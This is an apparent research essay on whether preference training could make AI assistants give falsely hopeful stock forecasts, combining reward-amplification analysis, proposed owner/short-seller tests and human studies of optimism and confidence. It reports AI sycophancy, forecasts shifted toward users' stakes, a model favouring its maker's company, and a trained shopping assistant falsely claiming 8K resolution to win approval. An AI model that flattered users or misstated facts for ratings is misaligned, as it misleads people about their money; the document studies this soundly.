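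With $\beta$ below about 0.1, training on these scores would slightly reduce the share of hopeful answers. But at $\beta = 1$ that share rises from 30% to 37%, and at $\beta = 5$ it reaches 75%. Training has almost eliminated the wild promises and made the mild ones much more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that a majority preference can produce a negative average gap, and that stronger training can reverse the direction of the change. The reversal can also favour accuracy, if a few accurate answers score far higher than everything else. An experimenter who wants to predict the effect of strong training therefore has to look at the highest-scoring answers of each type as well as the averages.

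### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a question and the user gets the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues find that

$$\text{change in hopeful share} = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. More candidates mean more pressure, much as a larger $\beta$ does. The difference is that selection depends only on how answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are.

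This makes the simple version of the example much more extreme. If every hopeful answer scores 0.20 more than every accurate one, a hopeful answer is selected whenever at least one candidate is hopeful. With four candidates, the chance of that is 76%, so best-of-4 has the same effect as training at $\beta = 10$. A gap of 0.01 would give the same result, because best-of-4 uses only the ranking of the scores.

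In practice, the two types' scores overlap, which weakens the effect considerably. Suppose each type's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are still 0.20 apart. Even choosing the best of 100 answers then raises the hopeful share only from 30% to about 41%. Training at a given $\beta$ would have the same effect as before, because the extra variation is the same for both types. Shapira and colleagues also used best-of-N to check their prediction against reward gaps they measured in public reward models.

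### When hope would not grow

The last row of the table shows the most obvious way the argument could fail, which is that raters may slightly dislike false hope. If they pick it only 45 times in 100, the same training reduces the hopeful share to 14% at $\beta = 5$ and 5% at $\beta = 10$. Optimisation amplifies whatever preference the reward contains, but the theory doesn't predict which way raters lean.

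Hopeful answers also stay rare if the starting model almost never writes them. A 55-to-45 preference at $\beta = 10$ raises their share from 0.1% to only 0.7%. In practice the increase could be even smaller, because training can reward only answers the model writes.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only an exact match. A model that already produced it 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%. One that started at about 0.5% reached just 10%, and one that never produced it learned nothing. But when near misses earned partial credit, the model that started at 0.5% reached nearly 50%. Hope resembles the partial-credit case because a forecast can be slightly more hopeful than another. If raters prefer a forecast of 50% to one of 42%, and 60% to 50%, training could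 raise forecasts to 75% in small steps, even if the starting model never gave one that high.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, suggests that base models show some forms of it more than others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Every base model already gave some weight to a wrong claim in the question, and more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. However, base models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every post-trained model changed its answer more often than its base model did. Amplification explains the first behaviour well because the base models already showed it. It explains the second less easily, because a rare behaviour needs a large reward gap or another source,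 such as the examples developers use in fine-tuning, to become common. For hopeful forecasts, the base model could supply the 30% and preference training could then raise it.

A third possibility is that other rewards outweigh the preference for hope. Rewards for the same answer add up, so an extra 0.30 for accuracy would change the gap from 0.20 to −0.10 and shrink the hopeful share to 14% at $\beta = 10$. With an extra 0.10, half the gap would remain and the share would still rise to 54%. The accuracy reward can be small, but it has to apply to forecasts. Rewarding correct mathematics or working code doesn't change the gap between two stock forecasts unless what the model learns from those tasks carries over to forecasting.

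*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models playing games in which a familiar tool usually works but switching is sometimes better. Rewarding them for results generally moved them toward the best decision, and closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and perfect play on new problems. But when the models rarely succeeded by switching during training, it strengthened their habit of using the familiar tool. Similarly, a model that nearly always gave hopeful forecasts might produce too few accurate ones for an accuracy reward to reinforce.

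### Raters judge the forecast before it resolves

Raters who wanted to penalise false hope would often fail to recognise it. Until the stock recovers or fails, they can judge only whether the forecast seems right, and the answer itself influences that judgment. A persuasive case for recovery makes recovery seem more likely, which makes the answer seem more helpful. The reward therefore depends partly on the expectations the answer creates.

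*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping assistants. The assistant could see each product's features and price, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers and chose the better of two conversations as soon as the customer had made a decision. As training on these choices went on, satisfaction rose, but the customers' actual benefit fell until they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the models on offer had 8K resolution, when neither did.

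Liang and colleagues then trained a second assistant on judgments made after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. In a study with 200 participants, people at first rated the two assistants almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the original assistant, which was trained on immediate judgments, and 3.69 to the second. After people learned whether their purchases met their requirements, the original assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the original assistant and 23% for the second.

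This is good evidence that immediate approval can reward false expectations, but it isn't quite evidence about forecasts, because the assistant misstated facts it could see and a customer who unpacked the television would know at once. Learning what happened to a stock reveals much less about whether a forecast was accurate. If the stock's chance of recovery really was 42%, the hopeful forecast of 75% will look better than the accurate one 42% of the time. Raters who waited for the result and chose whichever forecast came closer would still prefer the accurate one 58% of the time. That gives a gap of 0.32 in favor of the accurate forecast, which is enough to cut the hopeful share from 30% to about 2% at $\beta = 10$.

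Having raters wait for the outcome doesn't always help, however. Suppose the true chance that a stock recovers is 60% and the hopeful forecast is 90%. The hopeful forecast is closer whenever the stock recovers, so raters who waited would prefer it 60% of the time. The solution is to score the size of each forecast's error instead of asking which forecast was closer. If the error is squared, the accurate forecast has a lower average penalty (0.24) than the hopeful one (0.33).

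Developers can use simulated outcomes instead of waiting several years for real ones. Liang and colleagues use a simulator that doesn't take into account what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't improve its score by creating false expectations. They argue that this works even if the simulator makes some mistakes. But a simulator that overestimates stock returns would make hopeful forecasts look accurate. Developers could use historical results instead, provided the assistant hasn't already learned them.

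### Removing the preference from the reward

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction for agreement. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They look for the trained model that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, but otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. Exactly one model meets this description, and the penalty that produces it is

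$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting ones. Applied to hope in the simple example, the penalty is just the reward gap, 0.20, at any $\beta$. Subtracting it keeps the hopeful share at 30%. If training would have reduced hope anyway, the penalty is zero.

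Calculating a separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all questions. It prevents sycophancy from growing on average, but sycophancy could still grow on some questions. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Soubki and colleagues suggest the same kind of penalty for any unwanted trait.

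Altering the reward model has given mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed from several reward models the internal direction that separates agreement with a user from disagreement. It then measured how often a model that had favoured the right answer switched to a user's wrong suggestion. The rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% for one reward model on one set of questions, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for another on mathematics problems.

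A penalty of this kind has two further limits when applied to hope. It stops training from adding hope but doesn't remove what the starting model already had, so 30% of answers would still be too hopeful. It also needs a detector for false hope. Agreement with a false belief is fairly easy to identify when the right answer is known, but whether "about a 75% chance" is false hope depends on the stock. Penalising every high number would make the assistant too gloomy about stocks that are likely to recover. The detector therefore needs reliable odds for each question, and a developer who had those could reward accurate forecasts directly.

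## What the fund evidence predicts for AI advice, and how to test it

If the people who rate AI answers want what fund buyers want, each explanation for fund buying predicts different behavior from an assistant trained on their ratings, so an experiment can distinguish between the explanations.

### Five predictions

If raters reward hope, forecasts will lean toward the outcome the user wants. A shareholder will get higher odds that the stock will rise than someone who profits from a fall. A model that is merely bullish would give everyone the same inflated odds, and a model that agrees with users would lean toward what they believe will happen, regardless of what they want. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models sycophancy as this kind of agreement, with answers pulled toward the user's prior belief.

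A model's forecasts may also be biased towards particular companies, regardless of what the user hopes. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had users ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst while mentioning a company they might invest in. Claude Opus 4.8 gave lower odds when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. Both investors would want the bubble to last, so their hopes can't explain the difference. GPT models didn't show this bias.

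A second prediction comes from Heaton and Pennington's surveys, where many people thought a good return was more likely once they heard about hard-working analysts. If raters respond the same way, they should prefer a confident story about why a stock will recover to a base rate (the share of similar stocks that recovered), even if both answers give the same odds. But raters may just like detail. If so, they should rate an equally long answer about the base rate, with the number of stocks and the years they cover, as highly as the story.

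Financial advisers catered to clients' preference for sectors that had recently done well, so an assistant might oversell recent winners, especially to users who are already excited about them. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) describes a working paper in which one version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 assets, mostly large technology companies, and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia. That could be pandering, or the model's training data could contain more about Nvidia than about most companies. If the training data explains the picks, the base model should make similar ones, and they should also include companies in the news for doing badly.

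The trust theory predicts that a warm assistant will lead nervous savers to take more risk even if the assistant's forecast stays the same. A chatbot could also encourage investing just by explaining how investing works. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, an experiment with 374 people, those with access to a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. However, the experiment varied access to information, not the chatbot's warmth.

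Two studies outside this setting suggest that warmth alone has little effect on people's judgments and choices. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a friendly style didn't influence users' social judgments, though it did affect how they saw the model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that the share of a chatbot's arguments that took people's side predicted its effect on their choices better than its flattery did.

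Finally, trusting clients are slow to leave a manager who does badly, so a failed forecast shouldn't lower an assistant's ratings much. If users learn from results instead, ratings should drop, as they did when shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study found out what they had bought. An experimenter could give everyone the same hopeful forecasts for several stocks, show each participant how one randomly chosen stock did, and compare the ratings from those who saw a rise with the ratings from those who saw a fall.

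Most of these predictions depend on people rewarding flattering answers, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions* reports that people clearly prefer unconditional validation. But Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,500 participants rated a chatbot slightly less useful when its instructions made it more sycophantic. The chatbot was already sycophantic without those instructions, so people may like some validation but not want more.

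### Where the analogy breaks down

A fund company profits from optimism about its own funds, but an assistant earns no fees from them. If its training rewards approval, telling a short seller, who profits when the price falls, that it will fall should earn as much reward as telling an owner that it will rise. Forecasts that change with the user's position are therefore stronger evidence that training has taught an assistant to please users than forecasts that are optimistic for everyone. Uniform optimism is still some evidence, because most people who ask about a stock probably own it or want to, and training could teach a model to please the typical user.

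An assistant can also argue for index funds. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), a chatbot argued against people's misconceptions about money, including the belief that active funds tend to earn more, because researchers had instructed it to take the opposite side. But a model that can make this argument may not apply it when a user asks about their own fund. Balsinde (2026), summarising a finance talk, reports that language models largely showed the investor biases under study despite demonstrable knowledge of the concepts.

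Fund companies sell investments, whereas an assistant is trained on many kinds of task, and stock forecasts are probably a tiny part of that training. The model could learn to favor the user's interests from other tasks. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, found that models acting as lawyers could adopt the client's version of events and use their legal knowledge to support it without checking it. A model with that habit might do the same for a shareholder, even if no rater had ever compared two stock forecasts. So even if raters showed no preference for hopeful financial answers, the model could still give hopeful financial advice.

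### An owner, a short seller and a bystander

*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) reports a version of the necessary test, run on people. Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. Some were "farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and the rest were "bakers", who earned more if it was low. Everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy. On average, the farmers predicted a price £452 higher than the bakers did, in a market where prices ranged from £4,000 to £16,000.

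Both groups of students saw the same charts, so a shared misreading can't explain the gap. The gap also didn't shrink when the maximum accuracy bonus rose from £1 to £5. That counts against Brunnermeier and Parker's theory of hopeful expectations, in which people should have less false hope when it costs them more.

A researcher can test an assistant by asking it repeatedly for the chance that a stock will be higher in a year, changing only what the user says about their position. The table gives invented forecasts for a stock whose true chance of rising is 52%.

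| What shapes the forecast | Owner | Bystander | Short seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's hopes | 60% | 52% | 44% |
| Bullishness toward everyone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Bullishness whenever money is at stake | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Doubt about whatever the user has bet on | 44% | 52% | 60% |

Without the short seller, the first and third rows would look identical.

People usually buy stocks they believe in, so "I own this stock" reveals a belief as well as a hope. It would be better to use an owner who inherited the shares, and to add someone who has to buy shares next month and, like Mayraz's bakers, wants a lower price. The researcher could also have the owner say that they expect the price to fall. If the forecast then drops, the model is responding to that belief.

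The question should ask for a probability rather than advice, since good advice depends on the person. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) changed only a household's answer about its tolerance for risk, and the recommended share of stocks moved by an average of 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of that may be sensible tailoring, but a stock's chance of rising doesn't depend on whether the person asking inherited shares in it. The advice also moved by 0.6 to 4.2 points when the same prompt was run twice, so a researcher needs many replies to each version.

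Three more checks would help:

- Ask about a fall as well as a rise, in separate chats. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. If a model gives a stock a 55% chance of rising and a 51% chance of falling, splitting the difference gives 52% for a rise, and the apparent bullishness disappears.
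- Add a personal detail that shouldn't matter. *The Price of Agreement* has a control of this kind, in which the user is an expert on technology stocks who often appears on television. If that also moves the forecast, the model may be reacting to any personal detail and not to the stake.
- Find out which side the model takes by itself. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) first forces a model to choose, then states which way the user leans and asks for help with the decision, presented either as the user's own or as somebody else's. Because of the favouritism Betley and colleagues found, AI companies are a poor choice of stock for the main test.

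Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant tells owners a stock has a 62% chance of rising, tells bystanders 55% and tells short sellers 47%, and that such stocks rise 52% of the time. The stake effect is the forecast given to owners minus the forecast given to short sellers, or 15 points. General bullishness is the forecast given to bystanders minus the true rate, or 3 points.

A test that used only bystanders would detect the 3-point effect but miss the 15-point one. Cho and Koshiyama's *OptimismBench* is such a test, because its instructions describe the model as an outside observer of other people's situations. Averaging the forecasts for all three users wouldn't help either, because the low forecast for short sellers offsets much of the high one for owners, which leaves an average of about 55%.

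### Checking forecasts against outcomes

The signed error is the average forecast minus the share of times the event happened, so a positive number here means that the forecasts were too bullish. The Brier score measures the size of the errors without their direction. It is the average squared difference between each forecast $p_i$ and its outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

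$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster gives the same probability $p$ every time and the event happens a share $q$ of the time, the score equals $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$. For the invented assistant, this gives:

| Who is asking | Forecast | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 62% | +10 points | 0.2596 |
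| Bystander | 55% | +3 points | 0.2505 |
| Short seller | 47% | −5 points | 0.2521 |
| (Accurate forecast) | 52% | 0 | 0.2496 |

The Brier scores are close together because nearly all of each one comes from the unpredictability of stock prices, even for the accurate forecast. A ten-point error adds only 0.01. The signed error shows the bias much more clearly, but it can miss errors that cancel out. If a model's forecasts were ten points too high on half the stocks and ten points too low on the other half, its signed error would be zero, and only the Brier score would reflect the errors.

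Distinguishing a 3-point bias from luck with reasonable confidence would take about 1,100 independent outcomes. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so a researcher would need forecasts spread over many years. The stake effect is far easier to establish because it requires no outcomes. The stock's chance of rising doesn't depend on who is asking, so 62% and 47% can't both be right.

### Finding where the lean comes from

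A researcher could give the base model the same questions, written as a transcript that ends just before the adviser states a percentage. If the base model's stake effect is also 15 points, the effect came from pretraining. If it is 4 points, post-training added the other 11, though only an experiment that changes the preference data can show whether human approval caused that increase.

Researchers can test reward models more directly. They can write pairs of answers with the same tone, length and reasoning, one giving a 62% chance of a rise and the other 52%, and have the reward model score both as replies to an owner and to a short seller. If the model has learned to reward hope, the 62% answer should score above the 52% answer for the owner and below it for the short seller. If the 62% answer scores higher for both, the model favours bullishness. Further pairs could keep the forecast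 at 52% and vary only the warmth, or replace the base rate with a confident story, to check whether the model is rewarding sympathy or storytelling rather than hope.

### What researchers have tried so far

No published study seems to have run the whole test, but several have run parts of it. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *CheatBench*. They asked nine current models for the odds that the AI bubble would burst within five years, first with no context and then in a prompt from a user about to invest in an AI company. They also asked for seven other forecasts, such as the chance of a crewed Mars landing by 2040, with no context and in prompts from users in the field who believed or doubted that the predicted event would happen.

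Their score is the average shift toward the user's side, as a percentage of the largest shift possible. A model that starts at 50% can move at most 50 points, so a 10-point shift counts as 20%. Scores ranged from 9 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to 35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The invented assistant, with its 15-point stake effect, would score about 15.

However, sycophancy doesn't explain all of this shift. In an earlier round, Phan and colleagues also tried a user who was a short seller and would gain if the bubble burst. Every model lowered its odds of a burst for this user too, which matches bullishness whenever money is at stake, the third row of the table of invented patterns. The models may still have lowered the odds more for the investor than for the short seller, but the paper doesn't give the sizes.

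The questions about beliefs give even less support to the idea that models tend toward good news. Two Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved 1% to 7% of the available room toward believers but 22% to 34% toward sceptics, even though most people would welcome several of the events, such as a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease. DeepSeek moved about equally far both ways. Phan and colleagues picked these seven questions because earlier trials showed movement in both directions, so the results can't show how common such shifts are.

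Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, had the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, a small older model, reply to 15,206 posts about stocks from the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets. A language model then estimated how likely the stock was to rise, based on each post together with a reply. When the base model made the estimates, they were 10.8 percentage points higher with the chat model's replies than with human replies, and 2.2 points higher with the base model's replies.

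The chat model was also more bullish than people when the post argued that the stock would fall. Simply agreeing with the writer would not produce that, which suggests that post-training added general bullishness, at least in this model. But the study measured the impression a reply gives, not a stated forecast, and it varied the writer's opinion without saying what the writer owned. The forum's human commenters may also be unusually sceptical, though that wouldn't explain why the chat model was more bullish than its base model.

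Conlon and Schwardmann compared users who leaned in opposite directions on 30 tasks, including a forecast of the S&P 500 three years ahead. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's side. But a chatbot could favor the user's side in its arguments without changing the odds it would give. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes an unfinished MIT project that distinguishes "numerical" sycophancy, where the estimate moves toward the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, where only the tone does. The project will measure both in leading models.

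## Experiments on people: do they reward hope and confidence?

Preference training can make a model's forecasts more optimistic only if something in the preferences favours optimistic forecasts. Psychologists studied related questions long before chatbots existed, using human or fictional advisers. They have learned a fair amount about how people respond to confidence, but less about how people respond to hope. Most newer experiments with AI advisers vary several factors at once.

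### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

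An invented example shows how this preference can favor the less accurate forecaster. Suppose the moderate adviser gives a 70% chance to the stocks he expects to rise and 30% to those he expects to fall, and he is right about 70% of each group. The extreme adviser sorts the stocks in the same way but says 95% and 5%. Both are on the right side of 50% equally often, but the moderate adviser's Brier score is 0.21, and the extreme adviser's is 0.27, which is worse than always saying 50%.

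Price and Stone found that an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought he was, and even how many of his judgments they thought had been correct. They explain the preference by a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. This shortcut is reasonable when only knowledgeable people can sound sure, but it works badly with a language model, which can sound confident about anything.

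Choosing more thoughtful raters might not help. The third experiment suggested that students who enjoy thinking hard (those with a high "need for cognition") were more drawn to the overconfident adviser than other students were. This single result comes from one student sample, so it may not hold up.

The heuristic doesn't favour hope as such. If the extreme adviser in the example puts half the stocks in each group, his average forecast is 50%, the same as the moderate adviser's.

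### Sounding sure while giving uncertain odds

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, forecast the outcome, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. As in earlier research, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they picked the adviser who gave uncertain advice more often than the one who gave certain advice.

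The same researchers also measured whether people follow advice, not just how they rate it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies, most of them about sports results, with 17,615 people in total. In one, participants guessed how many points two American football teams would score between them, then saw a statistical model's guess. Some saw only the best guess, such as 45 points. Others also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the model's, and accurate submissions earned a bonus.

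In all but one of the 12 studies, people followed the advice at least slightly more when it came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant. The effect didn't depend on the width of the range, the quality of the advice or information about the adviser's record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range makes an adviser more credible to people who know the world is uncertain. A range also exposes bad guesses, because people have a reason to abandon their own number if it falls outside the range.

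These results are good news for accurate assistants. People will probably prefer almost any other reply about the fallen stock to one that opens with "I really can't say". But they don't seem to mind a reply that states uncertain odds confidently, such as "of the stocks that fell by half or more, about 42% recovered".

The two lines of research aren't fully consistent, because both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities and people still preferred the more extreme one. People may accept probabilities in general but take one near 50% as a sign that the adviser doesn't know much. If so, they would prefer a forecast of 75% for the fallen stock to one of 42% simply because 75% is further from 50%, and they would prefer 25% to 42% for the same reason. An experimenter who found that people preferred 75% would need to test 25% as well before concluding that they preferred hope.

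Gaertig and Simmons, reviewing earlier work, note that people prefer overconfident advisers to calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily find out who was right. Someone rating a two-year stock forecast today can't yet check whether it was right.

### Feeling hopeful and overestimating the odds

The best-known result on hope seems to support the worry about AI assistants. In *Prescribed Optimism* (Armor, Massey and Sackett, 2008), 383 people read about someone facing a financial investment, an application for an academic award, an operation or a dinner party. A third of them said what kind of prediction it would be best for that person to make, on a scale from −4 (extremely pessimistic) through 0 (accurate) to +4 (extremely optimistic). The average answer was +1.12. The most common was +2 ("moderately optimistic"), which made up 32% of answers, compared with 18% for "accurate".

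The remaining participants described the predictions that the person in the story, or they themselves, would actually make. Both averages were +0.82. Participants apparently thought that people are too optimistic and also that they should be more optimistic, except in the investment story, where they didn't think people should be more optimistic.

Armor and colleagues also varied the stories. When the person controlled the decision but had little control over the outcome, participants recommended more optimism after the decision (+1.15) than before it (+0.48). Buying a stock is roughly this kind of decision. If raters feel the same way, they should tolerate a rosy forecast more when someone already owns the stock than when they are thinking of buying it, although an owner may still have to decide whether to sell.

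Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, asked why people recommend optimism. Participants read, for example, that Jane had invested in a new business with a 65% chance of success, and used a slider to show what she should *think* her chance was. They recommended more optimism when Jane needed motivation to work hard than when she had important decisions to make, such as how to plan her other finances. In another experiment, people expected optimism to improve results mainly where a person's own actions strongly influenced them.

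So people seem to value optimism because they think it is useful, but they also overestimate how useful it is. When Tenney and colleagues manipulated how optimistic people felt before a test, optimism made them persist longer but improved their performance less than others predicted.

A shareholder can't make a stock recover by working harder. On this account, people should see little use in giving a shareholder false hope, and more in giving it to a founder, a student or a patient facing months of rehabilitation. An assistant trained on people's choices might therefore exaggerate a start-up's chances more than a stock's, and tests that use only stocks could miss most of the exaggeration.

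Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, suspected that the word "optimistic" produced much of the original result. It can mean keeping one's spirits up, which doesn't require misjudging the odds. In the first of three studies, 331 students read versions of the award, surgery and investment stories in which the person had little or no control over the outcome. Half answered the original question about optimism, and the other half said whether the person should underestimate, accurately estimate or overestimate the likelihood of success. Both scales ran from −2 to +2, with accuracy at zero.

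| Story | Should the person be optimistic? | Should the person overestimate the odds? |
|---|---|---|
| Award | +0.48 | −0.49 |
| Surgery | +0.60 | −0.04 |
| Investment | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Average | +0.37 | −0.23 |

With the second question, the recommendation changed from mild optimism to mild pessimism. The original question contained the words "best" and "ideal", which might have made answers more optimistic, so two further studies removed them. People still recommended feeling optimistic and thinking optimistically, but not overestimating the odds. The three studies included 663 students.

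The investment row is the most relevant here. Students recommended almost no optimism about the investment even with the original question, perhaps because the cost of a mistake about money is obvious.

The second question is also poorly worded, because "overestimate" names a mistake and few people will recommend a mistake. Tenney and colleagues avoided this by showing participants the true chance and asking for a number, and participants chose higher numbers for people who needed motivation. Together, the two papers most likely mean that people accept some inflation of the odds when they think it will help someone perform, and little or none when it can't.

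This distinction strongly affects whether preference training produces false forecasts or only a kind tone. A model can satisfy raters who reward only the feeling of hope with a warm reply that still puts the chance of recovery at 42%, but it has to raise that number if they reward higher odds. The students' answers fit raters who reward only the feeling better, at least for investments.

However, what people recommend may not match what they choose. Nobody in these experiments was rating an adviser. Participants were also told in the second question that one of the options was an overestimate, whereas a rater who reads "75%" in an AI answer isn't told whether it is too high. A rater who disapproves of false hope could still pick that answer because it seems true. Mayraz's student "farmers" leaned toward the high prices they hoped for despite a bonus for accuracy, and they presumably didn't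 think they were overestimating.

Neither the fund studies nor these experiments varied only how hopeful an adviser's forecast was. An experiment that did would be cheap and would directly test the first link in the chain, whether people reward hope.

### A cheerful adviser and a careful one

The closest experiment with AI advisers is small. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people at a university and split them between two studies. Each participant played an investor described in a written profile, such as a cautious saver who wanted regular dividends. Participants told an AI adviser what they were looking for, discussed four stocks with it one at a time, then ranked them. The adviser ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

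In one study, 31 participants with usable data tried two versions of the adviser. Takayanagi and colleagues instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and somewhat anxious. The extroverted version used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and it tended to pass over serious drawbacks. After talking to it, participants ranked options less like a financial expert did, with an average correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.26 for the conscientious version (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). Even so, participants were more willing to use the extroverted version again, rating their willingness at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.89 for the conscientious one.

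This seems to be an example of the problem, but the evidence is limited. With 31 people ranking four stocks each, the difference between 0.12 and 0.26 could easily be due to chance. The claim that people trusted the worse adviser more rests on a single question about emotional trust, where the full group's scores were nearly equal (5.15 and 5.04). A clear difference appeared only among participants whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well. People rated the two advisers about the same on most of the other questions, including satisfaction and the usefulness of the suggestions.

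The personas also differed in warmth, confidence and how favourably they talked about the stocks. Participants may have liked any of these, or found an anxious adviser tiresome.

The other study suggests instead that people have trouble telling good financial advice from bad. The correlation with the expert's ranking was 0.31 when the adviser received a summary of the investor's preferences and 0.11 when it did not, but participants' ratings of the two versions differed clearly only on how well they provided financial knowledge. When the adviser had misunderstood what the investor wanted, the correlation fell to −0.23, so the conversation seems to have steered people toward the wrong stocks. If ratings barely depend on quality, a slight preference for cheerfulness can determine which answer people rate higher.

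### Strong wording and reliance

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, isolated the effect of confidence much better, though not on financial questions. They showed bilingual people hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening words of an AI's answer. Strong openings expressed near certainty, while weak ones used phrases like "I think it's". Participants then decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. The study had 45 participants for each of three languages besides English.

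People relied on the strongly worded answers about 65% of the time, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. They relied less on hedged answers, but hedging made less difference in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers treat "I think" as ordinary politeness. Rathi and colleagues also found, as had earlier work they cite, that plain answers that don't indicate any level of confidence can attract even more reliance than emphatic ones. An assistant can therefore gain people's reliance just by leaving out its doubts.

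How dangerous this is depends on the model. When Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a separate set of exam questions in English, 11% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Multiplying that by the English reliance rate of 66% gives about a 7% chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the user relies on it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 25%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions.

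The participants also didn't rate the answers, and people can rely on an answer without liking it. But a developer who treated users' acceptance of an answer as a sign of its quality would reward strong wording. Users can't look up a forecast as they could a trivia answer, so they would have even less to judge it by besides how it sounds.

### Agreeable advisers

The largest body of evidence on what people reward in AI advice concerns agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. It also finds that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one experiment, which the 2025 preprint describes in detail, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Some talked to a model that affirmed what they had done, and others to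 one that did not.

People who got the affirming model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

That is strong evidence that people can approve of advice that isn't good, but it applies only partly to forecasts. Being told that you behaved well in an argument is pleasant, and no later event will prove it wrong, whereas a shareholder who is told that a stock will recover will find out whether it does. People's preference for an affirming model over a deliberately unaffirming one also doesn't show how they would rate an adviser that was both sympathetic and honest.

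In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, users found an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, and they enjoyed it less. There was weaker evidence that they were less keen to have it for a later decision, a choice that had real consequences in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models and found that the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market.

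They also included a group who made their decisions without a chatbot, to test whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The extra-sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not reverse it. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that people with opposite leanings would end up further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

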